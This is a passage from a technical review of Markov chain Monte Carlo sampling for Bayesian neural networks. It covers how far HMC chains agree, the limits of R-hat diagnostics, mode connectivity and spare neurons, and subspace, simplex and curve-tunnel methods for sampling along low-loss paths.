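The chains also differed in some of their predictions. One chain agreed with the other two on 94% of ordinary test images, only slightly above the 92.7% agreement between HMC and the cyclical sampler, which uses much less compute. On corrupted images, agreement between the chains fell to 86%.

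*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzes the released HMC draws. One chain was less accurate than the other two on every type of corruption tested. New chains simulated by resampling the existing draws agreed on more than 94% of predictions across all the data considered. The differences between the real chains therefore seem too large to be sampling noise alone, although resampling can underestimate the noise when successive draws are correlated.

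Three chains are also too few to rule out a large region that none of them reached. If each random start had a 20% chance of leading to such a region, all three chains would miss it about half the time. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could hold most of the posterior probability, as with any Markov chain. They report no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but that is too generous given the 9% of CIFAR-10 values above their own limit.

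In *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) obtained highly accurate predictions from chains that had not converged in weight space. In a regression experiment in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), convergence diagnostics were reasonably good for the outputs but generally weaker for the weights. Adjusting the sampler improved the weight diagnostics but did not appreciably change the predictions.

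### Objections and a reply

The study surprised users of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. In the forum thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, one user expected the huge number of reordered copies to make sampling fail completely. Another argued that an R-hat limit of 1.1 was too loose, since Stan's documentation recommends 1.05 and newer research 1.01, and that the results indicated a lack of convergence.

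The complaint about the limit arises partly because there are different formulas for R-hat. Izmailov and colleagues used an older one, and their limit of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 in the usual version, which is slightly stricter than 1.05 but much looser than 1.01. The conversion is approximate because newer versions of R-hat also split the chains and rank the draws. The more serious objection is that an R-hat close to 1 cannot show that the chains have explored the whole posterior.

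Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote the 2021 study, replied in the thread that the posterior of a large network is like a shell of finely veined marble. The shell comes from the prior, because in high dimensions almost all weight vectors drawn from it lie at nearly the same distance from zero. For 270,000 weights with variance 1/5, that distance is about 232, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The veins are the parts of the shell where the network classifies almost every training example correctly and with high confidence. Hoffman expects them to be spread quite evenly around the shell, partly because of the network's symmetries and partly because a large network can fit the same data with many functions.

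Hoffman interprets the results more cautiously than the claim of stronger connectivity does. He takes the large R-hat values for some weights to mean that HMC did not find paths between different "basins of attraction", which he thinks have very irregular shapes. Reordered neurons could explain the disagreement between chains in the weights, but not the remaining disagreement in the predictions. He is not sure that anyone has obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network, though he considers the task "a lot less hopeless" than before.

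He also pointed out that the weight diagnostic can easily be misleading. One could randomly reorder the neurons after each draw, which is a valid Monte Carlo move because it changes neither the likelihood nor the prior density. This would make the weights from different chains look much more alike without helping the sampler reach any new functions.

The LessWrong post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that the HMC sampler does not cover the posterior properly. Its author starts from the premise that the HMC average generalises worse than ordinary training. This would be surprising if HMC had sampled the posterior correctly, because simple functions should occupy larger volumes of weight space and a correct sampler should favour them. The author suspects that the chains jump quickly between basins and spend too much time in small ones, which generalise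 poorly. On this view, a sampler has to mix in weight space, because that is where the posterior is defined.

On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than a single conventionally trained network (89.6% versus 83.4%). It did poorly only on corrupted images, which come from a different distribution than the training data, so even exact Bayesian averaging would not necessarily do well on them.

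Izmailov and colleagues attribute the poor results to the higher training loss of individual posterior draws, which averaging offsets on ordinary images but not on heavily altered ones. They tested this on handwritten digits with added noise. At one noise level, a conventionally trained network had an accuracy near 60%, while a single HMC draw had about 20%. When they lowered the temperature to 0.001, which favours weights with a lower loss, HMC did about as well as conventional training. Lowering the temperature also reduces the influence of volume, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chains did badly because they neglected large basins.

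A correct chain that jumps freely between basins spends the right share of its time in each, so rapid jumping would not be a fault in itself. The large R-hat values suggest instead that the chains rarely move between some regions. A sampler can predict correctly without visiting every reordered copy of a solution. But the post is right that agreement between predictions does not prove coverage, because chains can produce similar functions and still give the wrong total weight to regions that none of them has explored well. A commenter endorsed the objection without addressing the results on ordinary test images.

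### Path searches between posterior draws

A direct test of the stronger claim would search for paths between draws from different HMC chains. No published study appears to have done this for a full-size network.

*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (Xiao, Liu and Bamler, 2024) is the HMC study closest to this topic, though it matched the neurons of posterior draws without looking for paths between them. The researchers collected 1,000 HMC draws from a network with 512 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits, and the draws had a test accuracy of 98.4%. When they fitted a separate Gaussian to each weight, networks drawn from the fit scored 11.1%, about as well as guessing. After they reordered the neurons of every draw to match a reference draw, networks drawn from the new fit scored 82.3%.

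The improvement could have arisen because the sampler moved between different orderings of the neurons, or because matching reduced the wide variation in the weights of idle neurons. The remaining gap to 98.4% could come from the matching method, which Xiao and colleagues suspect works less well between networks with different losses. They measured loss barriers only between trained networks. Rossi and colleagues plotted the posterior density around matched draws and found a region of higher density between them, but the draws came from Gaussian approximations, not from HMC.

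Zambon and colleagues found low-loss paths in a small network between weights they had sampled by running about 10,000 HMC steps from trained solutions. They ran these steps at a low temperature, so the sampled weights had a much lower loss than typical draws from the ordinary posterior. When they repeated the experiment with about 820 photographs of cats and dogs instead of random inputs, they still found low-energy paths, but the energy along them was more uneven.

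Their results for networks with far more weights than training examples help explain the planar plots of the 2021 study. With 200 examples, the chains were never trapped, yet the loss along a direct route between two draws still peaked in the middle at all but the lowest temperatures. (They kept the length of the weight vector fixed along each route, which made the routes arcs instead of straight lines.) A chain can therefore mix easily even when there is a barrier on the direct route between two draws.

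Theory for simple models describes which samples a path can connect. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) calculates the typical barriers between randomly sampled solutions of one of the simplest non-convex network models. With few enough training examples per weight, some unusual solutions have direct zero-error paths to most others, so the solution space is shaped like a star with these solutions at its centre. With more training examples per weight, barriers appear and the star shape breaks down.

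Zambon and colleagues extend the calculation to networks with one hidden layer and find the same shape when the weights greatly outnumber the examples. The straight path between two random zero-error solutions crosses a barrier, but a path with one bend avoids it by passing through a solution that classifies the training examples by a wide margin. The calculation counts training errors, which can stay at zero while the cross-entropy loss changes. Such wide-margin solutions are rare among zero-error solutions, so a sampler that draws uniformly from the set would hardly ever pass through the bend.

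## Multi-chain experiments that compare the layers of a network

The long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains on image and text classifiers gave mostly the same predictions, but some of their weights differed. Sommer and colleagues examined where in a network chains differ and found that, in small networks, they settle on separate values in the first layer but overlap in deeper layers.

The experiments used fully connected networks and six regression datasets from the public UCI repository, ranging from 308 examples about yachts to 45,730 about proteins. These problems were small enough to run up to 12 chains of the No-U-Turn Sampler from different random starts. Each chain had 10,000 warm-up steps followed by 8,000 draws, or 4,000 on the two largest datasets.

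### Separate peaks in the first layer

To compare layers, Sommer and colleagues sampled a network with six hidden layers of eight tanh neurons and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. They picked two weights at random from each layer and plotted the draws from ten chains. In the first layer, the draws formed tight, separate clusters. Deeper in the network, the clusters spread out and merged, and in the output layer the draws were concentrated again.

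Three further measurements gave similar results. The variance of the weights within a chain grew with depth but fell in the last layer. Straight lines fitted to the successive values in each chain were steeper in deeper layers. Weights in the deeper layers also contributed most to the three directions in weight space along which each chain varied most.

The slopes are the most ambiguous of these measurements. A converged chain should show little trend over thousands of draws, so a steep slope may mean that the chain is still drifting slowly. But weights with a larger variance also tend to have steeper slopes.

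Chains can overlap in a plot of two weights without sharing a connected region. Suppose two chains sample Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres differ by 1 in each of 100 weights. For any single weight, the two clusters merge into one smooth peak. But the centres are 10 standard deviations apart in the full space, and a chain would almost never cross between them because the density at the halfway point is less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at either centre.

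Separate clusters in the first layer do not necessarily represent different functions. Two chains can find the same solution with its neurons in a different order, and if the data determine the first-layer weights precisely, the copies appear as separate peaks.

Sommer and colleagues conjecture that spare capacity causes the pattern. Neurons in the first and last layers have limited freedom because they connect directly to the inputs or the output. Neurons in between can take many different values and even swap roles, as long as the network's output stays in the right range. The researchers infer that a sampler may only need to cover the few distinct modes in the early layers, so the number of chains need not grow with the network's size.

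### Spare neurons under a Gaussian prior

Kobialka and colleagues studied how spare neurons and the prior together shape the posterior. They found the same layer pattern in ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. On the airfoil data, they collected 10 million draws from 10,000 chains. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated. In a network with only three hidden neurons, the draws instead formed distinct, symmetrical patterns.

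Their theory explains why spare neurons make individual weights look unconstrained. Take a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden neurons, which predicts $\beta x$ with

$$\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}.$$

Even if the data fix $\beta$ exactly, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as $M$ grows, and the covariance between a neuron's two weights is $\beta/M$, or 0.01 for $\beta=1$ and 100 neurons. Each weight can therefore look as if it came from the prior even though the data completely determine the network's function.

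ReLU networks also have continuous sets of weights on which both the function and the prior density stay constant. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $a$, and a spare neuron has weights of zero. Kobialka and colleagues show that the two neurons can share the work, with weights

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(u,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\rho}\,(u,a).$$

The two neurons' combined output does not depend on $\rho$, because they contribute $1-\rho$ and $\rho$ times the original output. The sum of squared weights doesn't change either, so the posterior density stays constant as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1 and the spare neuron replaces the original. For ReLU networks, this path is better than the earlier three-step path for moving a neuron, which raises the energy along the way.

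The density is constant on the set of smallest weights that fit the data, but the probability of each split of the work between neurons also depends on volume. On the set itself, the shares have a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2, which favours uneven splits. When Kobialka and colleagues include the volume close to the set, the parameter becomes $(p+1)/2$ for a network with $p$ inputs, which favours more even splits. With five inputs and two neurons, a given neuron would then have less than 1% of the work in only about one draw in 100,000. One neuron would therefore rarely take over completely from the other despite the flat energy, which is another example of an entropic barrier. The calculation applies only near the set, so it doesn't give the rate at which neurons swap roles in the full posterior.

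Another of their results suggests a simple reason why the first and last layers stand out. For a ReLU network without biases and with the same prior variance $\tau^2$ in every layer, let $d_l$ be the number of weights in layer $l$ and $W_l$ its weight matrix. Then the quantity

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{\tau^2}-d_l$$

is the same for all layers. It measures how far the layer's expected sum of squared weights departs from the prior's. Consider a network with five inputs, several hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. The first layer has 80 weights, each middle layer has 256, and the last has 16. If the common departure is 40, the average squared weight is 1.5 times the prior variance in the first layer, 1.16 times in the middle and 3.5 times in the last. Layers with few weights thus depart more from the prior, although this calculation does not predict how many peaks they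 have.

Kobialka and colleagues also looked directly for spare neurons in networks with one hidden layer. They grouped neurons with similar activity on the training data and tested whether shifting outgoing weight among them changed the output. In larger networks, nearly every posterior draw contained groups in which the shift left the output almost unchanged. This supports the idea that spare capacity creates flat directions for a sampler to move along.

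The experiments do not establish that chains travel between distant solutions. The smooth plots pool thousands of chains, each started from its own trained network, and could look the same if every chain stayed near its starting point. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that a single chain is unlikely to switch between different assignments of neurons to roles. They found that LPPD largely levelled off after 10 to 20 chains and took this, together with the smooth distributions, as a sign of a connected posterior. But LPPD would also level off if the posterior had many separate regions containing similar functions.

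### Averaging one layer at a time

Experiments on trained networks also show differences between layers. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) replaced one layer of a trained network with the average of that layer and the same layer in a separately trained network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging any single layer barely raised the training loss, but averaging all the layers at once produced a large barrier.

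They then averaged more and more layers, starting from either end of the network, and the barrier appeared once the group included the middle layers. This can be consistent with the finding that posterior draws overlap most in the middle, because neurons that can swap roles are likely to have different roles in two separately trained networks, and averaging them would then disrupt both. A sampler may therefore be able to move freely in a layer where averaging two solutions works poorly.

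The results of Adilova and colleagues on a small network for handwritten digits are closer to those from the chains. They moved the weights of one layer at a time toward those of a second trained network, and the loss rose noticeably only for the first layer.

For deep linear networks, the squared loss is provably convex along a straight line that changes only one layer. There is so no barrier on the line, but it ends at a hybrid of the first network and one layer from the second, and this hybrid may perform badly. In ResNet-18, replacing some layers completely raised the loss. Finding no single-layer barriers at the halfway point therefore doesn't imply that a low-loss path connects the two networks.

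### Chains that never leave the start

A chain has to reach a mode before it can explore it. Sommer and colleagues counted how many chains from random starts predicted better than a linear model, which is an easy standard for a neural network to meet. The table shows the percentages on the airfoil data with a standard Gaussian prior.

| Hidden layers | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 2 neurons | 97 | 100 |
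| One layer of 8 neurons | 89 | 100 |
| One layer of 64 neurons | 36 | 64 |
| Three layers of 32 neurons | 0 | 67 |

Changing the scale of the prior from 0.1 to 10 hardly affected these percentages. In the failed runs, the sampler's automatic tuning went wrong early in the warm-up:

1. The sampler tries large steps from a poor starting point, and the chain rejects almost every move.
2. The tuning rule, which aims for an acceptance rate of 80%, makes the steps smaller.
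3. Once the steps are tiny, the energy barely changes and the acceptance rate recovers.
4. The chain spends the rest of the run close to its starting point.

In one example, most chains had reached this state within 100 warm-up steps.

Sommer and colleagues give two reasons why ReLU networks are so vulnerable. A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs zero and has zero gradient, so the sampler gets no information about how to change its weights. ReLU outputs also have no upper limit, so random weights in successive layers can produce very large predictions, whereas tanh keeps every neuron's output between −1 and 1.

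The evidence favours the second explanation. Leaky ReLU and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, helped very little, even though they still have a useful gradient for most negative inputs. A version of ReLU with an upper limit avoided the problem. Kobialka and colleagues calculate that, for a single positive input and symmetrically distributed weights, all $M$ neurons in a layer are switched off with probability $2^{-M}$. Wider layers should therefore be less affected by dead neurons, yet chains in the wider networks got stuck more often.

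These failures reveal little about barriers between good solutions, because the chains never found one. A warm start avoids the problem.

### Checking each chain separately

R-hat is hard to interpret for weights partly because solutions have equivalent copies and partly because the variance within a chain differs between layers. The same disagreement between chains therefore gives a high R-hat in one layer and a low one in another.

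Averaging R-hat over all the weights can hide a failure to converge in one layer. Suppose the chain means have a variance of 0.04 for every weight, while the variance within a chain is 0.032 in the first layer and 1 elsewhere. R-hat is then about 1.5 in the first layer and 1.02 in the rest. In the network with five inputs and six hidden layers of eight neurons, the first layer has fewer than 12% of the weights, so the average R-hat is at most about 1.08, which is below the traditional limit of 1.1.

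Sommer and colleagues propose computing R-hat within each chain and reporting the results by layer. They cut a chain into consecutive parts of equal length and treat the parts as separate chains. Before computing R-hat, they replace the values with their ranks and convert the ranks to a normal distribution, so that extreme values have less influence. With four parts, chains that predicted well had R-hat values close to 1.1 or lower.

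A low value means that the chain has settled, but not that it predicts well. To check this, Sommer and colleagues track the LPPD of each chain as draws accumulate. They suggest stopping a chain when its LPPD levels off and replacing chains that fail to settle. The LPPD of most chains levelled off after a few draws, but at different values.

### Good predictions from chains that disagree

Despite these differences, the combined predictions were good. The table gives the test errors for networks with two hidden layers of 16 tanh neurons. The data are scaled so that the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 1.

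| Dataset | Linear model | Random forest | Deep ensemble | One posterior draw | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.716 | 0.255 | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| Bike sharing | 0.790 | 0.231 | 0.365 | 0.362 | 0.253 |
| Concrete | 0.630 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.554 | 0.258 |
| Energy | 0.274 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Protein | 0.863 | 0.581 | 0.803 | 1.077 | 0.716 |
| Yacht | 0.612 | 0.072 | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

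Sommer and colleagues excluded the chains that did worse than the linear model. This favours the sampler somewhat, but at least 10 of the 12 chains remained in each case. The average over all chains beat the deep ensemble on every dataset, but a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on the bike-sharing and protein data.

Adding chains and taking more draws per chain both improved the LPPD, though adding chains generally helped more. Adding chains also made the uncertainty estimates more realistic. On the airfoil data, the prediction intervals were too narrow with few chains, but with ten chains they contained the true value about as often as they should.

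The chains nevertheless differed substantially in their predictions. Sommer and colleagues computed R-hat for the likelihood that each draw gives to the test data, and it was often above 1.1. They argue that a diagnostic should not penalise such differences, because visiting different modes makes the combined prediction good. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction. But chains that sampled the whole posterior correctly would eventually agree, so persistent disagreement means the starting points partly determine how much weight each mode receives.

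Izmailov and colleagues found much closer agreement in the predictions of their image and text classifiers. Part of the discrepancy may come from what the two groups measured. The likelihood over the whole test set can reveal a small but consistent difference in quality that is hard to see in individual predictions.

The amount of data per weight is another possible cause. The image classifier had more than six weights per training image. The two-layer network for the airfoil data had about 400 weights and 1,200 training examples, or about three examples per weight, and a similar network for the protein data had about 80. The chains differed most clearly on the protein and bike-sharing data, the two largest datasets. This fits the results of Zambon and colleagues, whose chains moved freely at every temperature when the weights greatly outnumbered the examples. It would also explain why much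 larger networks could be easier to sample in some respects.

The samplers differed too. Izmailov and colleagues simulated a very long trajectory for each draw, and the normalisation layers in their image classifier may have kept random starting weights from producing extreme outputs. Nearly all the chains failed in the HMC runs that Sommer and colleagues did with fixed settings. These runs used the same step size and trajectory-length rule as the original study, but only 10 warm-up iterations instead of 50, and the network had no such normalisation layers.

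*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) shows that whether chains agree can depend on the sampler alone. It tested samplers that move continuously through weight space and change direction at random times. On a medium-sized network, four ZigZag chains, which move in straight lines, reached the same noise estimate and test error from different trained starting points, with R-hat at most 1.04. Boomerang chains, which follow elliptical arcs, stayed near their starting solutions. Even the ZigZag chains mixed slowly, with an effective sample size of only 70 to 170, and agreement on noise estimate and test error doesn't guarantee agreement on every prediction.

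### Modes that compute different functions

A single chain that explored one mode thoroughly would be enough if all the modes were copies of one solution. To test how many chains are needed in practice, Wiese and colleagues ran 1,274 chains on a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh neurons and took one draw from each. The predictive distribution stabilised within these draws, which are a tiny fraction of the number of equivalent copies of each solution.

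The figure of 1,274 chains comes from a calculation that assumes three functionally different modes, which a new chain reaches with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. That many chains guarantee a 99% chance of finding all three, but the bound is very loose. Under the same assumptions, 56 chains would suffice, because the chance that all of them miss the rarest mode is $0.92^{56}$, or about 0.9%. The number of modes and their probabilities are also unknown in advance, which is a harder problem than the loose bound.

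Wiese and colleagues compared these results with the same number of draws from a single chain. On four of nine datasets, the two approaches differed by no more than 0.01 in LPPD. On the yacht data, however, the many chains scored 3.31 and the single chain 0.15, so relying on one chain is risky.

They looked for different functions directly by removing the equivalent copies from draws for a network with three hidden neurons. They reversed the signs of some neurons so that all of them lay in the same half of weight space, then grouped similar neurons from different draws and gave each group a fixed position in the layer. One mode remained on one artificial dataset and three remained on another, where each mode fitted a different curve to the data.

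In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) found functionally different modes in an even smaller network, with two hidden neurons and nine weights and biases. The network had to separate two classes at opposite corners of a square, with noise and unequal numbers of examples. The researchers used nested sampling, which starts with many points drawn from the prior and repeatedly replaces the lowest-likelihood point with one of higher likelihood. It estimates the total posterior probability of each mode by tracking how quickly the remaining volume shrinks.

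The researchers found 14 prominent modes. When they restricted the prior to rule out equivalent copies, two modes remained, and the average predictions were essentially unchanged. One of the two fitted the training data better than the other but did worse on new data.

Yallup and colleagues point out that the chance of a chain or an optimiser ending in a mode need not match that mode's posterior probability. Suppose one mode has 90% of the probability but attracts only half the chains. If the chains can't move between modes, pooling them gives that mode only half the weight, however long they run. Separate chains can therefore find all the relevant functions but weight them incorrectly, which makes the Bayesian model average wrong.

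Yallup and colleagues expect competition between different solutions to get worse in larger models, but the work on spare capacity suggests that larger networks have smoother posteriors. Experiments with two or three hidden neurons can't settle this, because such networks have almost no spare capacity. Nested sampling is limited to roughly 1,000 weights. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) estimates the total probability of the data under networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and its estimates were accurate enough to compare activation functions.

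## Sampling in a low-dimensional region built around a path

Sampling every weight becomes impractical as networks grow. The work needed for one independent draw grows roughly as $d^2$ for a random-walk chain and as $d^{5/4}$ for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where $d$ is the number of weights. Subspace inference reduces this work by sampling only along a few chosen directions in weight space. A plane that contains a low-loss path is an obvious candidate because it includes many good networks that make different predictions.

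### From a few coordinates to a full network

Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, write the weights as

$$w=\hat w+Pz.$$

The centre $\hat w$ is a good set of weights, the $K$ columns of $P$ are directions in weight space, and $z$ holds $K$ coordinates, between 2 and 10 in their experiments. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the centre and the directions, and keep them fixed.
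2. Put a Gaussian prior on $z$ and sample from $p(z\mid D)\propto p(D\mid \hat w+Pz)\,p(z)$.
3. Convert each draw of $z$ into a full set of weights, and average the predictions of the resulting networks.

Evaluating the likelihood still requires running the whole network over the training data. The method saves computation because the sampler only has to explore $K$ dimensions.

Subspace inference samples the posterior of a different model rather than the original posterior, because a plane has no volume in the full weight space. Izmailov and colleagues make this distinction, though they say the two models share many properties. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which extends subspace inference to language models, repeats the warning.

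This difference matters for mode connectivity because the subspace model ignores most of the width around a path. In the full posterior, the middle of a constant-loss path can hold almost no probability if the low-loss region around it is slightly narrower there in many directions. A two-dimensional plane containing the path includes at most one of those directions, so the subspace posterior gives the middle nearly as much probability as the ends. Sampling in the plane therefore cannot show how much of the full posterior lies along the path.

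### Random, trajectory and curve planes

Izmailov and colleagues compare three ways to choose the directions, two of which need only one trained network. They continue training this network at a high, constant learning rate, save the weights after each epoch and use the average of the saved weights as the centre. For a random plane, they draw random vectors and scale them to length 1, which takes almost no computation.

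The second kind of plane is spanned by principal components of the differences between the saved weights and their average. These are the directions in which the weights varied most during the extra training. They tend to coincide with the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, so small moves along them should change the predictions noticeably. For a network with 36 million weights, computing the components took four minutes on a laptop, whereas training took about eight hours on a graphics processor.

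Building the curve plane requires training two networks independently and then training a low-loss curve between them, which altogether takes about as much computation as training three networks. A curve with one adjustable point lies entirely in the plane through that point and the curve's two ends. The plane's centre is halfway between the ends, with one axis pointing to an end and the other to the middle of the curve.

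### Elliptical slice sampling

Izmailov and colleagues tried several methods for sampling $z$. Their main choice was elliptical slice sampling, which requires a Gaussian prior but no gradients or tuning. With the prior centred at zero, one step works like this:

1. Draw a second point $\nu$ from the prior. Together with the current point, it defines an ellipse of candidates, $z(\theta)=z\cos\theta+\nu\sin\theta$.
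2. Multiply the likelihood of the current point by a random number between 0 and 1 to get a threshold.
3. Pick a random angle $\theta$, and move to $z(\theta)$ if its likelihood is above the threshold.
4. Otherwise, shrink the range of angles so that the failed angle becomes its new limit, and pick again.

The search always ends because the range shrinks towards $\theta=0$, the current point, whose likelihood is above the threshold. The random threshold accounts for the likelihood, and the ellipse accounts for the prior. If $z$ and $\nu$ are independent draws from the same Gaussian, any point at a fixed angle on the ellipse has that distribution too, since $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$.

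For a small regression network, elliptical slice sampling in the plane containing the curve covered the bent region of high density well. Variational methods, including one that used a flexible neural network to shape the distribution, failed to fit this region.

But a chain that covers the plane well has not necessarily travelled along the path. Elliptical slice sampling checks the likelihood only at the new point, so it can jump over a barrier. This is especially easy in the curve plane because the centre is halfway between the two trained networks. Their coordinates are $z$ and $-z$, so every ellipse through one also passes through the other, at $\theta=\pi$. The sampler could move between the two modes even if no low-loss path joined them.

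### Why the likelihood needs tempering

With few coordinates and many examples, the data determine $z$ almost exactly. In linear regression, for example, with $K$ free coefficients, a flat prior, $n$ training examples and noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the fitted mean, averaged over the training inputs, is $Ks^2/n$. For five coefficients and 50,000 examples, that is a ten-thousandth of the noise variance. All draws then make almost the same predictions, so averaging them gains very little. The full network has many more uncertain directions, which the plane excludes.

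Izmailov and colleagues compensate by tempering the likelihood:

$$p_T(z\mid D)\propto p(D\mid z)^{1/T}\,p(z).$$

Here the temperature $T$ divides only the log-likelihood, so at a very high temperature the posterior is close to the prior. In the regression example, tempering multiplies the noise variance by $T$.

For image classifiers, cross-validation gave temperatures of 5,000 for random and principal-component planes and 10,000 for curve planes. At a temperature of 5,000, the 50,000 training images count for as much as ten images normally would. On CIFAR-100, any temperature between 1,000 and 10,000 worked well, but near 1, subspace inference did not improve on ordinary training. The experiments on full posteriors instead used temperatures below 1.

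At such high temperatures, the spread of the draws depends strongly on the chosen $T$ and the prior for $z$. The spread is therefore a result of tuning and does not measure the uncertainty in the original posterior.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, examine the same problem with a Gaussian approximation around one trained network. They keep the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. If the average loss has curvature $\lambda_j$ in one of these directions, the noise variance is $s^2$ and the prior variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the ordinary posterior variance is

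$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{n\lambda_j/s^2+1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

It shrinks as $n$ grows. Dropping the factor $n$, which is equivalent to tempering with $T=n$, stops the shrinkage.

Edeling and Coveney added directions until their 90% intervals contained at least 90% of a held-out set. On a small regression problem with 50 training examples, the ordinary posterior needed 31 directions and the tempered one needed 2. With 1,000 examples, the ordinary posterior needed 43 and its predictions became clearly worse, while the tempered one still needed 2. On concrete strength data, three directions were enough for the tempered posterior, but the ordinary one covered only about 60% of the held-out set even with 50 directions.

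### Results for the different planes

Izmailov and colleagues first compared the subspaces on an artificial regression problem with 400 points in three separate intervals. Predictions should become less certain in the gaps between intervals and beyond the data. Uncertainty barely increased in these regions with a ten-dimensional random subspace. It did increase with a ten-dimensional principal-component subspace, and the two-dimensional curve subspace gave the most adaptive uncertainty. They judged this from plots and did not report scores.

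They also compared the planes on CIFAR-100, using a 164-layer residual network. The single network in the table uses the averaged weights at the centre of the first two planes. Recalibration rescales its class scores by one constant to correct overconfidence. Lower negative log-likelihood is better.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.737 | 80.2 |
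| Single network, recalibrated | 0.677 | 80.2 |
| Random plane | 0.686 | 80.2 |
| Principal-component plane | 0.665 | 80.5 |
| Curve plane | 0.649 | 81.6 |

The curve plane did best despite having only two dimensions. However, recalibrating the single network gave about two thirds of the same improvement in log-likelihood without sampling. The random plane did slightly worse than recalibration and didn't improve accuracy.

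The difference between the random and principal-component planes is uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. It gives the same log-likelihood for the random plane in one table and the principal-component plane in another, and it describes both planes as five-dimensional in one place and ten-dimensional in another. Neither inconsistency affects the curve plane's lead in accuracy.

That lead could also come from the second independently trained network in the curve plane, since averaging two such networks usually helps even without a path. The comparison does not include an ensemble of the two endpoints, or one of three networks, which would take about as much compute as the curve plane. In the earlier experiment by Garipov and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 networks from a path beat its two endpoints but only matched three independent networks.

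On the UCI regression datasets, Izmailov and colleagues report results only for the principal-component plane. On a dataset about aircraft elevators, sampling in this plane raised the test log-likelihood from −0.54 for an ordinary network to −0.35, and its 95% intervals contained 94% of the true values instead of 86%. A Gaussian fitted to the training trajectory scored −0.37, so sampling in the plane added little. On the pol dataset, elliptical slice sampling did worse than ordinary training, scoring −0.19 compared with 1.07, although the sampler's results varied widely between data splits.

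### Simplexes that join several networks

A plane through a curve contains only one pair of trained networks. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* joins several networks through shared connecting points, which it trains one at a time. The objective for each new point is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}L(\phi_h)-\lambda\log V,$$

where $V$ is the total volume of the simplexes and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_H$ are random weight settings inside them. Five settings per step were enough. The first term keeps the average loss low, and the second stops the simplexes from collapsing. One of the resulting structures joins seven VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 through nine connecting points.

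To make predictions, the method draws weights uniformly from the simplexes and averages the outputs of the resulting networks. Because it draws the weights directly, no Markov chain has to travel between the modes. Uniform sampling treats the posterior as constant inside the simplexes and zero outside, but the true density varies inside them, so the draws are not posterior samples.

The paper's main prediction results come from separate simplexes, each built from one trained network, so they do not need paths between modes. Three VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 had a test error of about 6.2% as an ordinary ensemble and about 5.7% when each was made a corner of its own triangle. Adding a corner takes 10 epochs, compared with 200 to train a network. Prediction takes more compute than with the ordinary ensemble, because the method averages the predictions of 25 networks instead of three.

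On an artificial regression problem, the simplexes also gave wider and more realistic uncertainty estimates than the curve plane did. Low-loss regions around single networks can therefore contain enough variety to improve an ensemble.

### Tunnels that follow the curve

In many dimensions, a flat region around a curve consists mostly of networks with high loss. Suppose a straight tunnel of low loss runs the full length of a cube and is a tenth as wide as the cube in every other direction. The tunnel fills a tenth of the square in two dimensions, but only $10^{-19}$ of the cube in 20 dimensions. A prior that covers the whole flat region therefore puts nearly all its probability where the loss is high.

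Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, use coordinates that follow the curve instead. They begin with $K+1$ control points $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_K$, each a full set of weights, which define a Bézier curve:

$$b(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{K}{k}(1-t)^{K-k}t^k\,\theta_k,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

All the control points, including the two ends, start at random weights and are trained together, whereas the search for a curve between two trained networks keeps the ends fixed. Each step computes the gradient at a random point on the curve and uses it to update every control point. A step therefore takes little more computation than in ordinary training, but the computer has to store $K+1$ networks.

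Because the ends are free, a tunnel need not connect modes that separate training runs would find. Dold and colleagues found that random gradient noise kept lengthening the curve after the loss had levelled off, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. A penalty on large weights could stop this growth or, in extreme cases, make the curve collapse. The range that the sampler can explore therefore depends partly on the optimiser's settings.

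The next step adds width. At each $t$, one direction points along the curve and $K-1$ perpendicular directions $\kappa_j(t)$ point sideways, all within the flat region that the control points span. A point in the tunnel is

$$w(t,\xi)=b(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\xi_j\,\kappa_j(t).$$

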